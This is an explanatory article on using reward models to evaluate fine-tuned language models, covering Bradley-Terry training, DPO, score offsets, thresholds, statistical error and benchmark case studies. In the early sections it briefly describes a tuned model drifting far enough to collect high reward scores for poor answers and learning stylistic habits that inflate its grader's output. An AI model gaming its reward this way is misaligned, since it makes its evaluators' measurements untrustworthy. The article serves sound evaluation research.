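# Evaluating fine-tuned language models with a reward model alone

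## What does it mean to evaluate a fine-tuned model with a reward model?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward score. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the answer people preferred gets the higher score. Some laboratories call it a preference model. Developers mainly use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers that score higher. Researchers also use it to test a fine-tuned language model. They have the language model answer a set of prompts, score the answers with a reward model, and report the average score, or the share of comparisons won, as a measure of the language model's quality.

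### How developers fine-tune a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, points out that this goal is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Fine-tuning is further training, on much less data, that brings the model closer to the second goal.

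In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the SFT model. Raters compare answers that the model has produced, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The language model then answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this last stage as

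maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the reward score of answer y to prompt x. KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution of answers has moved from that of its starting model. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If a model used to give two possible answers equally often and now gives one of them 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With no change it is zero. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers charge that price because a reward model is accurate only on text fairly close to the text it learned from, and a language model that wanders far enough can collect high scores for poor answers.

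Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They showed that at the optimum an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes reports that simpler methods of this kind work better in many cases. Because DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model, a researcher who wants reward scores for a DPO model usually uses a reward model that someone else trained.

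### From pairs of answers to one number

To build a reward model, developers commonly take a copy of a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

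probability that people prefer a to b = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the loss −ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), which is small when the preferred answer already scores well above the other.

If a reward model scores answer a at 1.5 and answer b at 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers answer a. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater prefers b, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training makes a larger adjustment, raising b's score relative to a's. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the predicted probability or the loss. Bradley-Terry training therefore determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their zero point. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, point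 out that the zero point could in principle shift from prompt to prompt.

Developers train reward models in different ways. For Meta's chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, collected over 1.4 million comparisons of their own. They asked raters how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, and trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was strong.

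The formula does not require a human rater, however. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, tuned five very small language models on children's stories, news articles and encyclopaedia text. They made their preference pairs by damaging ordinary passages and treating the undamaged text as preferred. They cut a sentence off halfway, shuffled the order of sentences, or swapped in a continuation from another example. A high score from a reward model trained this way can mean, at best, that an answer looks complete, orderly and on topic.

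The proxy is the score that a researcher optimises or reports, and the reference judgement is the independent measure that the proxy stands for, such as expert ratings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. That is right for most reward models, but the preferences are those of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues note that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers.

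### The evaluation, step by step

The usual procedure is short.

1. The researcher sets aside held-out prompts, meaning prompts that the model under test did not see in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training and the test set.
2. Each model answers every prompt, normally once and under the same settings. The comparison is often between the tuned model and the model it started from.
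3. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt.
4. The researcher reduces the scores to a mean for each model, a win rate (how often one model's answer outscores the other's), or the share of answers above a chosen threshold.

Haque and colleagues followed this pattern with 200 held-out prompts for each pairing of model and text collection. Their largest gain came from Pythia-410M tuned on the stories, whose mean score rose from −4.28 after SFT to −2.92 after PPO. They estimated the win rate instead of counting wins prompt by prompt. They divided the gain in the mean, 1.355, by the combined spread of the two sets of scores, about 5.4, and used a normal curve to convert the result to a win rate of 59.9%. Because the gain is small relative to the spread, an answer from the SFT model would still outscore one from the PPO model about four times in ten.

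Hasanaliyev and colleagues stress that a reward score applies to a piece of text. A language model can produce many different texts for one prompt, so they score a model on a prompt by its expected reward, the average reward over the answers it might give. They estimated this average by sampling 32 answers. Sampling one answer per prompt estimates the same quantity and takes less computation.

Researchers also use reward scores to pick answers, which can distort an evaluation. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt from the same language model and found that the highest score kept rising with the number drawn, while the median stayed flat. If an evaluation compared best-of-n answers from one model with single answers from another, and scored both with the reward model used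 for picking, it would show a gain even if the two models were identical.

### Why researchers use reward models as graders

The first reason to use a reward model is that it is cheaper and faster than human evaluation. Haque and colleagues tested fifteen pairings, each with 200 prompts and two versions of the model, so a human study of the same material would have needed 3,000 comparisons even with one rater for each. They ran all their experiments in about 16 hours of GPU time. Touvron and colleagues chose among candidate versions by reward score "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and reserved human raters for the major versions.

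A reward model's scores are also repeatable, since a researcher can store the model and run it again next year on the same answers, with the same result. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, preferred a reward model to GPT-4 partly because of GPT-4's usage limits and varying outputs. Open-ended answers differ in many ways that people care about, and Hasanaliyev and colleagues observe that listing those ways in advance and scoring each one would be onerous. A reward model instead learns an overall notion of goodness from the comparisons, so researchers don't have to write a list of criteria, but they also don't have one to inspect.

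A reward model differs from a single-purpose metric in its breadth, a contrast Gehrmann (2025) draws in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. ROUGE, a single-purpose metric, counts the words or word sequences a text shares with a reference text. It is crude, but anyone can say exactly what a rise in it means.

An LLM judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to grade or compare answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treats such judges as models that receive their grading task through instructions, without special training for scoring. Readers can inspect those instructions and object to them. For example, the prompt for GPT-5 as judge in *Reward Auditor* (2025) names logic, accuracy and depth as the criteria, and a reader may think safety should be among them. A reward model's criteria are instead implicit in its training pairs.

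The two are getting harder to tell apart. *GRAM* (2025) describes generative reward models, in which a language model predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Some also write a critique before giving a score, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). For someone reading an evaluation, the scorer's training data and whether the tuned model was trained against that scorer matter more than what the scorer is called.

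### Held-out prompts and independent scorers

Papers that report reward scores often stress that the test prompts were new to the model. This prevents a model from scoring well by remembering training prompts, but the scores can still be misleading if the same reward model was used in training. PPO strengthens whatever raises that reward model's output, including habits of style that carry over to any prompt, so those habits will also raise scores on new prompts.

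Haque and colleagues used held-out prompts but graded the results with the same reward model they had used in PPO. On children's stories, their tuned SmolLM2-360M scored 2.41, against 1.35 and 1.32 for two publicly available models of similar size. Only their model had trained against that scorer, so the gap combines any improvement in the stories with a closer fit to the scorer, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. On news articles, both public models scored higher than theirs. On encyclopaedia text, the tuned model gained 0.27 in reward while its ROUGE-1 overlap with the reference text fell from 0.206 to 0.141. Haque and colleagues link the fall to more varied wording, which may well be right, but confirming it would require a reader or at least a different scorer.

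A scorer that played no part in tuning may still not be fully independent, because it may have been trained on the same data. In Pant's study, the borrowed reward model had been trained partly on the dataset used to tune the models under test. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a more independent scorer. It trains language models with various reward models, then has a separate GPT model judge their win rates against the starting model. But even a separate judge is not independent if its own verdicts were used to create the training pairs.

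*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses both LLM judges and human annotators to compare a model tuned by reinforcement learning with its base model. All four LLM judges favoured the tuned model, with win rates from 56.7% to 62.0% and loss rates below 17%. The human annotators, who did not know which model had written which answer, called more ties. By majority, they gave the tuned model 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. The annotators were few and not experts, and the paper treats the human evaluation as a diagnostic check. Still, it provides a reference for checking the automatic judgements, and here both favoured the tuned model.

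### What readers may wrongly infer from a high score

Even a reward score from an independent scorer can mislead readers who take it as evidence that a model is factual, safe and useful over time. A reward model learns which answers raters chose. If raters chose a confident answer without checking it, the training pair records their choice but not the error, so factuality needs its own test. For example, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about 85% of the time, but that figure did not measure how often the models made things up. Ouyang and colleagues measured this separately, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, and found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

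InstructGPT's safety results were more mixed, despite the strong overall preference for its outputs. When prompted to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Helpfulness and safety can also conflict. Touvron and colleagues give the example of detailed instructions for making a bomb, which might count as helpful but are plainly unsafe. They trained two reward models, one for each quality. A single average over ordinary prompts would hide such a conflict.

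The reward model's score measures usefulness over time least well, because raters usually judge an answer when they read it, before anyone has followed the advice, run the code or asked a follow-up question. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in their human evaluation, in which raters judged only the final answer of a conversation. They suggested having people complete a task with the model and then rate the whole experience.

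## What does an average reward score measure, and how precisely?

Haque and colleagues reported that a tuned model's mean reward score rose from −4.28 to −2.92. The increase is informative, but neither score means much on its own, because the way developers train reward models leaves the scores without a natural zero.

### The constant that training leaves open

Take a trained reward model r and make a second one, r′, by adding to every score a constant that depends only on the prompt:

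r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two answers a and b to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose two reward models differ only by a constant added to every response to a given prompt, such as +3 for cooking questions and −3 for legal ones. The constant cancels when the scores are subtracted, so both models predict the same choices and have the same loss on every training pair. Collecting more pairs of this kind would never favour one model over the other.

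If two language models answer the same prompts, the average of c(x) adds the same amount to both mean scores and cancels in the difference. But if one model answered only the cooking questions and the other only the legal ones, the first would score 6 points higher even if their answers were equally good. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts the common uses of a reward score this way. The table follows that list and adds the case of different prompt sets.

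| Use of the score | Effect of a prompt-specific constant |
|---|---|
| Comparing answers to one prompt, including best-of-n | None |
| Comparing two models' means on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Comparing means on different prompt sets | Can change the gap or reverse it |
| Counting answers above one threshold | Can change the count |
| Keeping the top-scoring share of answers to many prompts | Can change which answers stay |

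The algebra shows that training does not fix the constant, but not how much the constant varies in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for human helpfulness ratings of the same answers. The reward models scored the answers to some prompts consistently higher than the answers to others, while human raters found them about equally good on average.

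Prompt length seems to affect the average score. In that comparison, all 17 released scorers gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half of single-turn prompts than to answers to the shorter half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the two halves. A model could therefore look worse just because its test set has longer prompts.

However, the prompt-level part of a score evidently reflects some real differences in quality between prompts. The same researchers tested this on HelpSteer, an older set in which human ratings do differ between prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's typical score before keeping the top 30% of answers, the kept answers were less helpful than those selected by raw score. This held for all six reward models, with drops of 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

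The simplest precaution when comparing language models is to give every model the same prompts. In each of 20 trials, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead randomly assigned each of five language models one of four prompt mixes. For some reward models, the ranking by mean score matched the ranking on the full prompt set in every trial, but for the worst one it differed in 12.

Different training data could determine the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between answers to different prompts. If raters made such comparisons too, c(x) would no longer cancel and training would have to fit it, up to one constant shared by all prompts. Most preference datasets lack such comparisons, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, advises against reading a raw score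 as an absolute measure of value.

### Why a threshold needs its own check

Researchers turn reward scores into pass rates partly because "66% of answers were helpful" is easier to understand than "the mean reward was −1.15". But a pass rate depends on where the reward scale's zero lies. If two models answer the same prompt and score 0.5 and −0.5, only the first passes a threshold of 0. Adding 1 to both scores would make both answers pass, and subtracting 1 would make both fail, even though the gap between them would not change.

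Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that 30% of answers passed on one half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, 26% to 35% passed. On HelpSteer2, 46% to 60% of answers passed the same threshold for five of the six reward models. The two datasets differ in where their answers came from and who rated them, so some of the rise may reflect better answers, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

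A researcher can find out how often a score threshold is wrong by testing it on labelled answers. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues treated answers with a safety score below 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, as unsafe. On their labelled test set, 89% of the answers this rule flagged were unsafe, but the rule caught only 55% of all the unsafe answers.

A reward model can have good pairwise accuracy without having a usable threshold. Touvron and colleagues added a term to their safety reward model's training loss to help it separate safe from unsafe answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of unsafe answers it caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its average pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The share caught could rise simply because all scores fell, so it does not fully measure improvement, but pairwise accuracy alone would not have revealed the large change in how many unsafe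 answers were caught.

### When the mean and the win rate disagree

A model can score higher than another on most prompts and still have a lower mean score, because the mean depends on the size of each difference, while the win rate counts only which model scored higher. Suppose two models answer three prompts, and the first model's score minus the second's is +0.2, +0.2 and −1.0. The first model wins two of the three comparisons, but its mean score is 0.2 lower because its one large loss outweighs its two small wins.

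The Bradley-Terry formula gives another summary by converting the three score differences into predicted chances of 55%, 55% and 27% that a rater prefers the first model's answer. These average about 46%, so raters would be expected to slightly favour the second model, although it lost two of the three comparisons. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how well the sizes of the score differences reflect raters' preferences.

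That spacing differs between reward models. Touvron and colleagues found that training a reward model to leave wider gaps between the scores of two responses when one was strongly preferred pushed its scores towards the extremes, into two clusters. A one-point gain on such a model isn't the same as a one-point gain on another.

Changing the scale of the scores can change which model has the higher mean. Suppose the first model scores 2.2, 2.2 and −5, and the second scores 2, 2 and −4. The three differences are the same as before, and the first model's mean is 0.2 lower. Some developers pass scores through the function σ to put them between 0 and 1. This shrinks the first model's large loss, because σ maps both −5 and −4 to values near 0, and the first model's mean is then about 0.009 higher. The first model wins two of the three comparisons on either scale.

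A researcher should report both the difference in mean reward and the win rate, counted prompt by prompt. Haque and colleagues calculated their win rate from the difference in means, so the model with the higher mean was bound to have the higher win rate. Plotting the difference for each prompt is better still, because a few dangerous answers among many good ones can go unnoticed in an average.

### How much the prompts contribute to the error

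Held-out prompts are a sample of the prompts people might send, and another sample would give a somewhat different mean reward. The standard error estimates how much the mean typically varies between samples. It is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean.

When two models answer the same prompts, the researcher should subtract their scores prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error from the differences. Their variance is

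Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

The covariance is usually positive, because a prompt that lowers one model's score tends to lower the other's. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference over 100 prompts is 0.20 with pairing and 0.28 without. Pairing also removes c(x), which would otherwise add to the spread of each model's scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing whenever practical. Averaging the scores of several sampled answers per prompt reduces the error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller.

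The largest gain that Haque and colleagues found, 1.355 points over 200 prompts, passes this test easily. Even without pairing, its standard error is about 5.4/√200, or 0.38, so the gain is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The win rate was still only about 60%, so a statistically clear gain can be modest in size.

For a pass rate p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual interval built from it assumes that the estimate follows a normal curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known pass rates and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes or fails every question, the interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer et al. recommend a Bayesian interval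 or the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples.

These calculations don't include error in the reward model itself. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained small reward models with the same settings, two versions ranked 15% to 19% of pairs of responses to the same prompt differently. Adding more test prompts would not remove this uncertainty.

### A worked case: the OPT-350M study

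In a study published in September 2025, Pant used reward scores for every measurement. He compared four versions of OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta: the original, one tuned with SFT, one with DPO, and one with SFT and then DPO. The tuning data came from Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

The test used 100 prompts from a held-out part of the same dataset. Fifty were ordinary requests, and the other fifty were sampled from prompts in the harmlessness portion that contained "kill", "murder" or "rape". Each model gave one answer per prompt, capped at 50 tokens, which is under about 40 words. The only scorer was the Open Assistant project's reward model, which had been trained partly on the same dataset.

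Pant then set two thresholds by inspecting examples. An answer to a harmful prompt counted as harmless if it scored −3 or above, and an answer to an ordinary prompt counted as helpful if it scored above −2. The combined score is the average of the harmless rate and the helpful rate.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Combined | Mean score, harmful prompts | Mean score, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
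| Original | 42% | 22% | 32% | −3.60 | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% | −3.52 | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% | −3.58 | −2.35 |
| SFT + DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% | −3.68 | −1.15 |

Plain SFT has the best harmlessness rate in the table, 48% against 44%. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the SFT + DPO model outperforms all the others on all metrics.

That difference is only two answers out of 50. The original model and SFT + DPO, at 42% and 44%, differ by one answer. Each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and the Wilson intervals are 29% to 56% and 31% to 58%. Even a paired comparison could not make a net change of one answer evidence of greater safety. The widest gap, between SFT and DPO, is still only about 1.2 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent.

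The helpfulness result is much firmer, and shows that the answers to ordinary prompts clearly changed in some way. The rate rose from 11 answers in 50 to 33, a difference of 44 percentage points with a standard error of about 9 on the unpaired calculation. Pant does not publish the prompt-by-prompt results, but even the least favourable pairing consistent with these totals would give a standard error below 12.

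It is less clear why the average score rose. Pant reports that the original model sometimes gave empty, incomplete or irrelevant answers, which scored very low, so some of the gain may come from the tuned models answering at all. That would be a real improvement, but a narrower one than general helpfulness. The tuned models had also learned from data that the scorer's developers used, so part of the gain may come from matching that dataset's style more closely. Because answers were capped at 50 tokens, the scorer never evaluated a complete long explanation.

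Empty answers cause a more serious problem on harmful prompts. An empty reply to a request for help with a murder is useless but harmless. The procedure still counts it as harmful if it scores below −3. Pant notes that such replies distorted the original model's harmlessness results.

The choice of threshold matters too. In Pant's inspection, harmful answers consistently scored below −4, while benign or neutral ones scored between about −2 and +1. All four models' mean scores on harmful prompts, from −3.68 to −3.52, fall between those ranges, where his examples are least useful for interpreting a score. SFT ranks first by both mean score and pass rate, but the order of the other three models is reversed, with SFT + DPO second by pass rate and last by mean. The differences are too small to give either ranking much weight.

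The lead in the combined score has the same weakness. SFT + DPO gave five more helpful answers than SFT and two fewer harmless ones, a net advantage of three answers in 100. The study supports the conclusion that fine-tuning raised this scorer's marks on ordinary prompts, but it does not establish which method made the model safest.

### The best case: Llama 2's check against human ratings

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues tested whether their reward models' scores could serve as an absolute measure of answer quality. They collected prompts for helpfulness and safety, asked three annotators to rate the quality of each answer on a 7-point scale, and plotted the average reward score against the human rating. They judged the reward models well calibrated overall with these ratings, and concluded that a score could measure the quality of a single answer even though the models were trained only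 on pairs of answers.

This is consistent with the algebra. Training does not determine c(x), but the same network scores every prompt, and what it learns may keep c(x) fairly steady across prompts. Touvron and colleagues had evidence that c(x) was steady enough in their reward models for scores to follow ratings on their test prompts.

They also did not rely on one scorer. They trained a second reward model on a variety of public datasets, and its scores did not diverge from the first model's. When they compared their chat model with ChatGPT, they also used GPT-4 as a judge, because their own reward model might favour their chat model. The chat model's advantage shrank under GPT-4, but the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons.

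The calibration check covers Meta's reward models, Meta's prompts and Meta's annotators' idea of quality. It concerns averages over many answers, so it offers less support for judging a single answer. Any errors in the ratings also affect the check.

The result also does not carry over to other reward models. Touvron and colleagues tested an Open Assistant reward model built on DeBERTa, the same base network Pant's reward model used, though they do not say which version. It picked the preferred answer in about 68% of Anthropic's comparisons but only about 54% of Meta's, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who uses someone else's reward model therefore needs to repeat the check on the prompts and answers under test, with at least a small set of new human ratings.

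## How often do reward models agree with people?

How often a reward model agrees with people depends on the reward model, the subject and the people. In tests published in 2026, one reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 57% of coding comparisons, and another did so in 88% of mathematics comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are pairwise accuracies, the most common measure of a reward model's quality. They show how well a reward model compares two answers, not how well it compares two language models.

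### What pairwise accuracy counts

To measure pairwise accuracy, a researcher takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. The reward model scores both answers, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. A preferred answer that leads by 0.01 counts the same as one that leads by 5. Researchers usually leave out pairs that people called a tie.

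*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It includes 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The best reward model tested on these votes, Athene-RM-70B, had an accuracy of 66.6%. A group of LLM judges voting together reached 68.6%.

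Those figures look low, but people also disagree with each other. If 15 of 25 raters prefer one answer, a scorer that picks it agrees with 60% of them, and no scorer could do better on that pair. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 independent judgements per item on open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", and raters often split over which answer was better. Reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models all matched human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when raters' tastes diverged. A low accuracy can therefore come from a poor scorer or from divided raters, and you can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

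A reward model's accuracy on easy pairs, one good answer and one bad, probably overstates how well it would judge two versions of the same model, because a tuned model and its starting model may give answers of similar quality. Even unrelated models often write much the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* found average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same request, on a scale where randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

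### From single answers to whole models

Researchers in machine translation have long tested automatic metrics in two ways, and Gehrmann recommends both for reward models. Answer-level agreement, which he calls segment-level, means that the scorer ranks individual answers as people do, while system-level agreement means that it ranks whole models as people do. He notes that a scorer can have one without the other, so researchers should measure the one that matches how they will use the scorer.

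A scorer can be mediocre on single answers and good at ranking models. Athene-RM-70B disagreed with a third of the votes in PPE, yet its ranking of the 20 language models in the data had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) This is possible because errors on individual answers can cancel. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on a share w of prompts, and the scorer has accuracy a whichever model wrote the better answer. Then

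A's win rate according to the scorer = ½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

If people prefer A's response 60% of the time (w) and the scorer agrees with them 66.6% of the time (a), the scorer gives A a win rate of 53.3%. It still ranks A first, but A's margin above 50% shrinks from 10 points to about 3. A researcher would need about 900 prompts to detect that smaller margin at two standard errors, compared with about 100 prompts with one human vote on each to detect the original margin.

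The errors cancel only if they don't favour either model. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a proprietary one that LM Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, had trained on more than five million human comparisons. It measured each reward model's pairwise accuracy against human votes, then ranked 18 language models by average reward and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's public leaderboards. For comparison, it also ranked the language models using only benchmark questions with right or wrong answers.

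| Measure | Coding | Mathematics | Specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, public scorer | 57.3% | 70.8% | 65.5% |
| Pairwise accuracy, proprietary scorer | 73.9% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Rank correlation with leaderboard, public scorer | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Rank correlation with leaderboard, proprietary scorer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation with leaderboard, right-or-wrong questions only | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

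On specialist knowledge, the two scorers differ by only 6 points in pairwise accuracy, but the proprietary scorer's ranking of the models almost matches the voters' ranking, while the public scorer's bears little resemblance to it. The public scorer's accuracy there is also close to that of Athene-RM-70B in PPE, yet Athene-RM-70B ranked the 20 models in that study very well. The two studies used different models, prompts and human rankings, so the comparison is rough. Even so, an accuracy of about 66% is evidently a poor guide to whether a scorer can rank models.

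The accuracies come from small samples, with 195 pairs for coding and only 120 for mathematics. The 95% interval around the public scorer's 57.3% accuracy on coding runs from about 50% to 64%, so its agreement with people on code may be little better than chance.

The proprietary scorer also had an advantage, because LM Arena runs the leaderboard that served as the reference. Much of the scorer's training data probably came from visitors to the same site, so it has likely learned the preferences of the people whose votes it has to predict. That makes it a good predictor of this leaderboard, but its accuracy there doesn't show how well it would match the preferences of doctors, teachers or a particular company's customers.

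Li and colleagues then combined reward scores with right-or-wrong results in a single statistical model. With the public scorer, the combined ranking had correlations of 0.79, 0.69 and 0.66 with the leaderboards for the three subjects. Right-or-wrong questions alone gave 0.76, 0.68 and 0.70, so the public scorer added almost nothing to the prediction of human votes. The proprietary scorer's average reward predicted those votes better than the right-or-wrong questions did. On everyday requests, which had no right-or-wrong questions to combine, the two scorers' rankings of the same 18 models had a correlation of only 0.25, so a researcher's conclusions could differ considerably depending on the scorer.

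### What RewardBench 2 tests

Most developers can't collect new human votes for every reward model, so they look at benchmark scores. Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its successor, Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. For most categories, the reward model is given one right answer and three wrong ones, and gets a point only if it ranks the right one highest, so random guessing gives 25%.

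The table shows how the six categories work and gives results for two reward models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the published results, 84.1%. The other, the public scorer that Li and colleagues used, came sixth with 78.4%.

| Category | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Top scorer | DualEval's public scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors | 84.6 | 79.9 |
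| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The result is incorrect | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 450 | It handles a harmful request wrongly, usually by complying | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is incorrect, on questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 72.9 |

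The ties category uses prompts with several equally right answers, such as "red" and "green" when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. This is the only category that takes account of the size of score differences.

The labels mark correctness rather than human preference. For factuality, Malik and colleagues had two language models check the answers and dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. They used programs to check whether answers followed precise instructions, and verified the mathematics and safety items by hand. Some factual errors arose naturally, while others came from models told to make subtle mistakes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, so including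 the planted ones probably raises the factuality scores above what they would be in ordinary use.

A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee agreement with voters. The public scorer ranked sixth out of more than 100 reward models on that benchmark, yet it matched voters on only 57% of the coding pairs in DualEval. RewardBench 2 has no category for code, and rejecting an answer to the wrong question is easier than rejecting the weaker of two competent programs.

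Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 scores and accuracy on PPE's human votes, across 17 reward models that they trained. Most of that correlation comes from two very poor models, with RewardBench 2 scores of 6.1 and 22.1. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.3, so RewardBench 2 scores do little to predict which reasonably good reward model agrees best with people. For example, one model with a score of 41.4 matched 62.2% of the human votes, slightly more than another with a score of 68.5.

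### Does accuracy predict what a reward model is useful for?

RewardBench 2 predicts success at best-of-n. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt from one language model and had 113 reward models choose among them, on seven sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. This makes sense, since in both tests a reward model has to find the best of several answers to one prompt. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct answers that the choice hardly mattered.

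The relationship was much weaker for PPO. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT and tested the results on nine sets of tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models used in PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-n average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the same model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
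| Three weak ones from the same family | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine good reward models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but results after PPO differed by only 1.2 points. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model with a benchmark score of 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The three built on a different base model had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-n, but PPO with them produced little improvement. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly. The worst reward models did score poorly on the benchmark, and one of them lowered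 the language model's result to 38.0.

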